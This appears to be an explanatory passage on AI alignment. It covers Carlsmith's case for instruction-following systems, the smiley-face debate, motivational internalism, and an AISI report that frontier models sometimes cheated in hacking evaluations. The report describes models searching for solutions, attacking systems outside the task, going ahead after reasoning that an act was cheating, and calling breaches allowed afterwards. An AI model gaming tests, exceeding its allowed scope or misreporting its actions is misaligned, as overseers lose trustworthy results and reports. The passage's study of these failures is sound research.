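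### How hard does the system have to search?

A learned model of value only needs to hold up under the amount of optimization actually applied to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current training methods won't get such goals exactly right. He concludes that developers shouldn't build systems that optimize for long-term goals in this way, and should aim instead for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power.

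Carlsmith expects this aim to tolerate more error because it concerns actions rather than the whole future. The system has to turn down the dangerous options it actually meets, and its reasons for refusing needn't be very human. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for ordinary work even though specially altered pictures can fool it. He admits that a system with even some long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful option that its reasons for refusing don't cover. He is more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky that relying on strange motives in machines smarter than people could work, but he still considers it extremely dangerous.

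Other researchers question whether a system with good values would search for high scores at all. A kind person doesn't look for the act that would most strongly trigger their sense of kindness. Their kindness affects which plans occur to them and which they drop, and it can do this even if they would misjudge some imaginable acts. Critics answer that a useful AI system must be very selective about its plans, whatever method it uses, so someone still has to explain why the selection favors good plans over ones that merely seem good.

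### Knowing what is good and caring about it

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed teaching machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine trained on smiles might fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognize faces better than people do and never confuse a smile with a microscopic picture of one.

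Readers of Grace's argument disagreed about what had worried Yudkowsky. Some took him to doubt that anyone could teach a machine such a concept from examples. In 2008 he had written that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". Others said he had always expected advanced machines to understand people perfectly well but not to care. The success of machine learning since 2008 has done a lot to answer the first worry but much less to answer the second.

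The second worry hardly comes up with color, since judging that a tile is red doesn't move anyone to act. But many philosophers hold that people who sincerely make a value judgment are normally somewhat motivated to act on it, a view called motivational internalism. J. L. Mackie's argument from queerness and Michael Smith's account of rightness both start from a link between value judgments and motivation.

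Developers can't infer a machine's motives from its moral verdicts, whether or not internalism is true. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If a machine labels an act cruel but has no tendency to avoid it, an internalist can conclude that the machine never sincerely judged the act cruel and only predicted that people would call it that. Internalism therefore affects how we describe the machine's state, but gives no assurance about what the machine will do. Philosophers who reject internalism think someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care at all, so on their view even a sincere verdict wouldn't show that the machine is motivated to act well.

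Carlsmith offers a more practical reason for hope. He agrees that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness from human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so the later training can build on those concepts. Evolution couldn't make early humans care about reproductive fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

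Current models give some evidence of how well this works. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. The rules specified what was off limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are minimums because the monitoring program may have missed some attempts.

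Part of this may be a failure to understand the rules. The task was to break into some systems and leave others alone, and when AISI asked models about what they had done, they often described it as allowed and called it wrong less than half the time. But in some runs a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, while in others a model considered the same question and held back. So even when models had clearly applied the concept of cheating to their own actions, it didn't always guide what they did.

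More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to cheat, and AISI suspects that the details of their training matter more. That fits the idea that caring about a rule is separate from understanding it. A more direct test would give models the same tasks with and without a rule against a particular shortcut. If they took the shortcut equally often either way, the rule would have no influence on them, even if they could describe it perfectly.

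Developers could try to make a model care about honesty or fair play by rewarding behavior that fits a reward model's learned concept of it. But training then favors anything that fits the learned concept, including any cheating that the reward model fails to detect.
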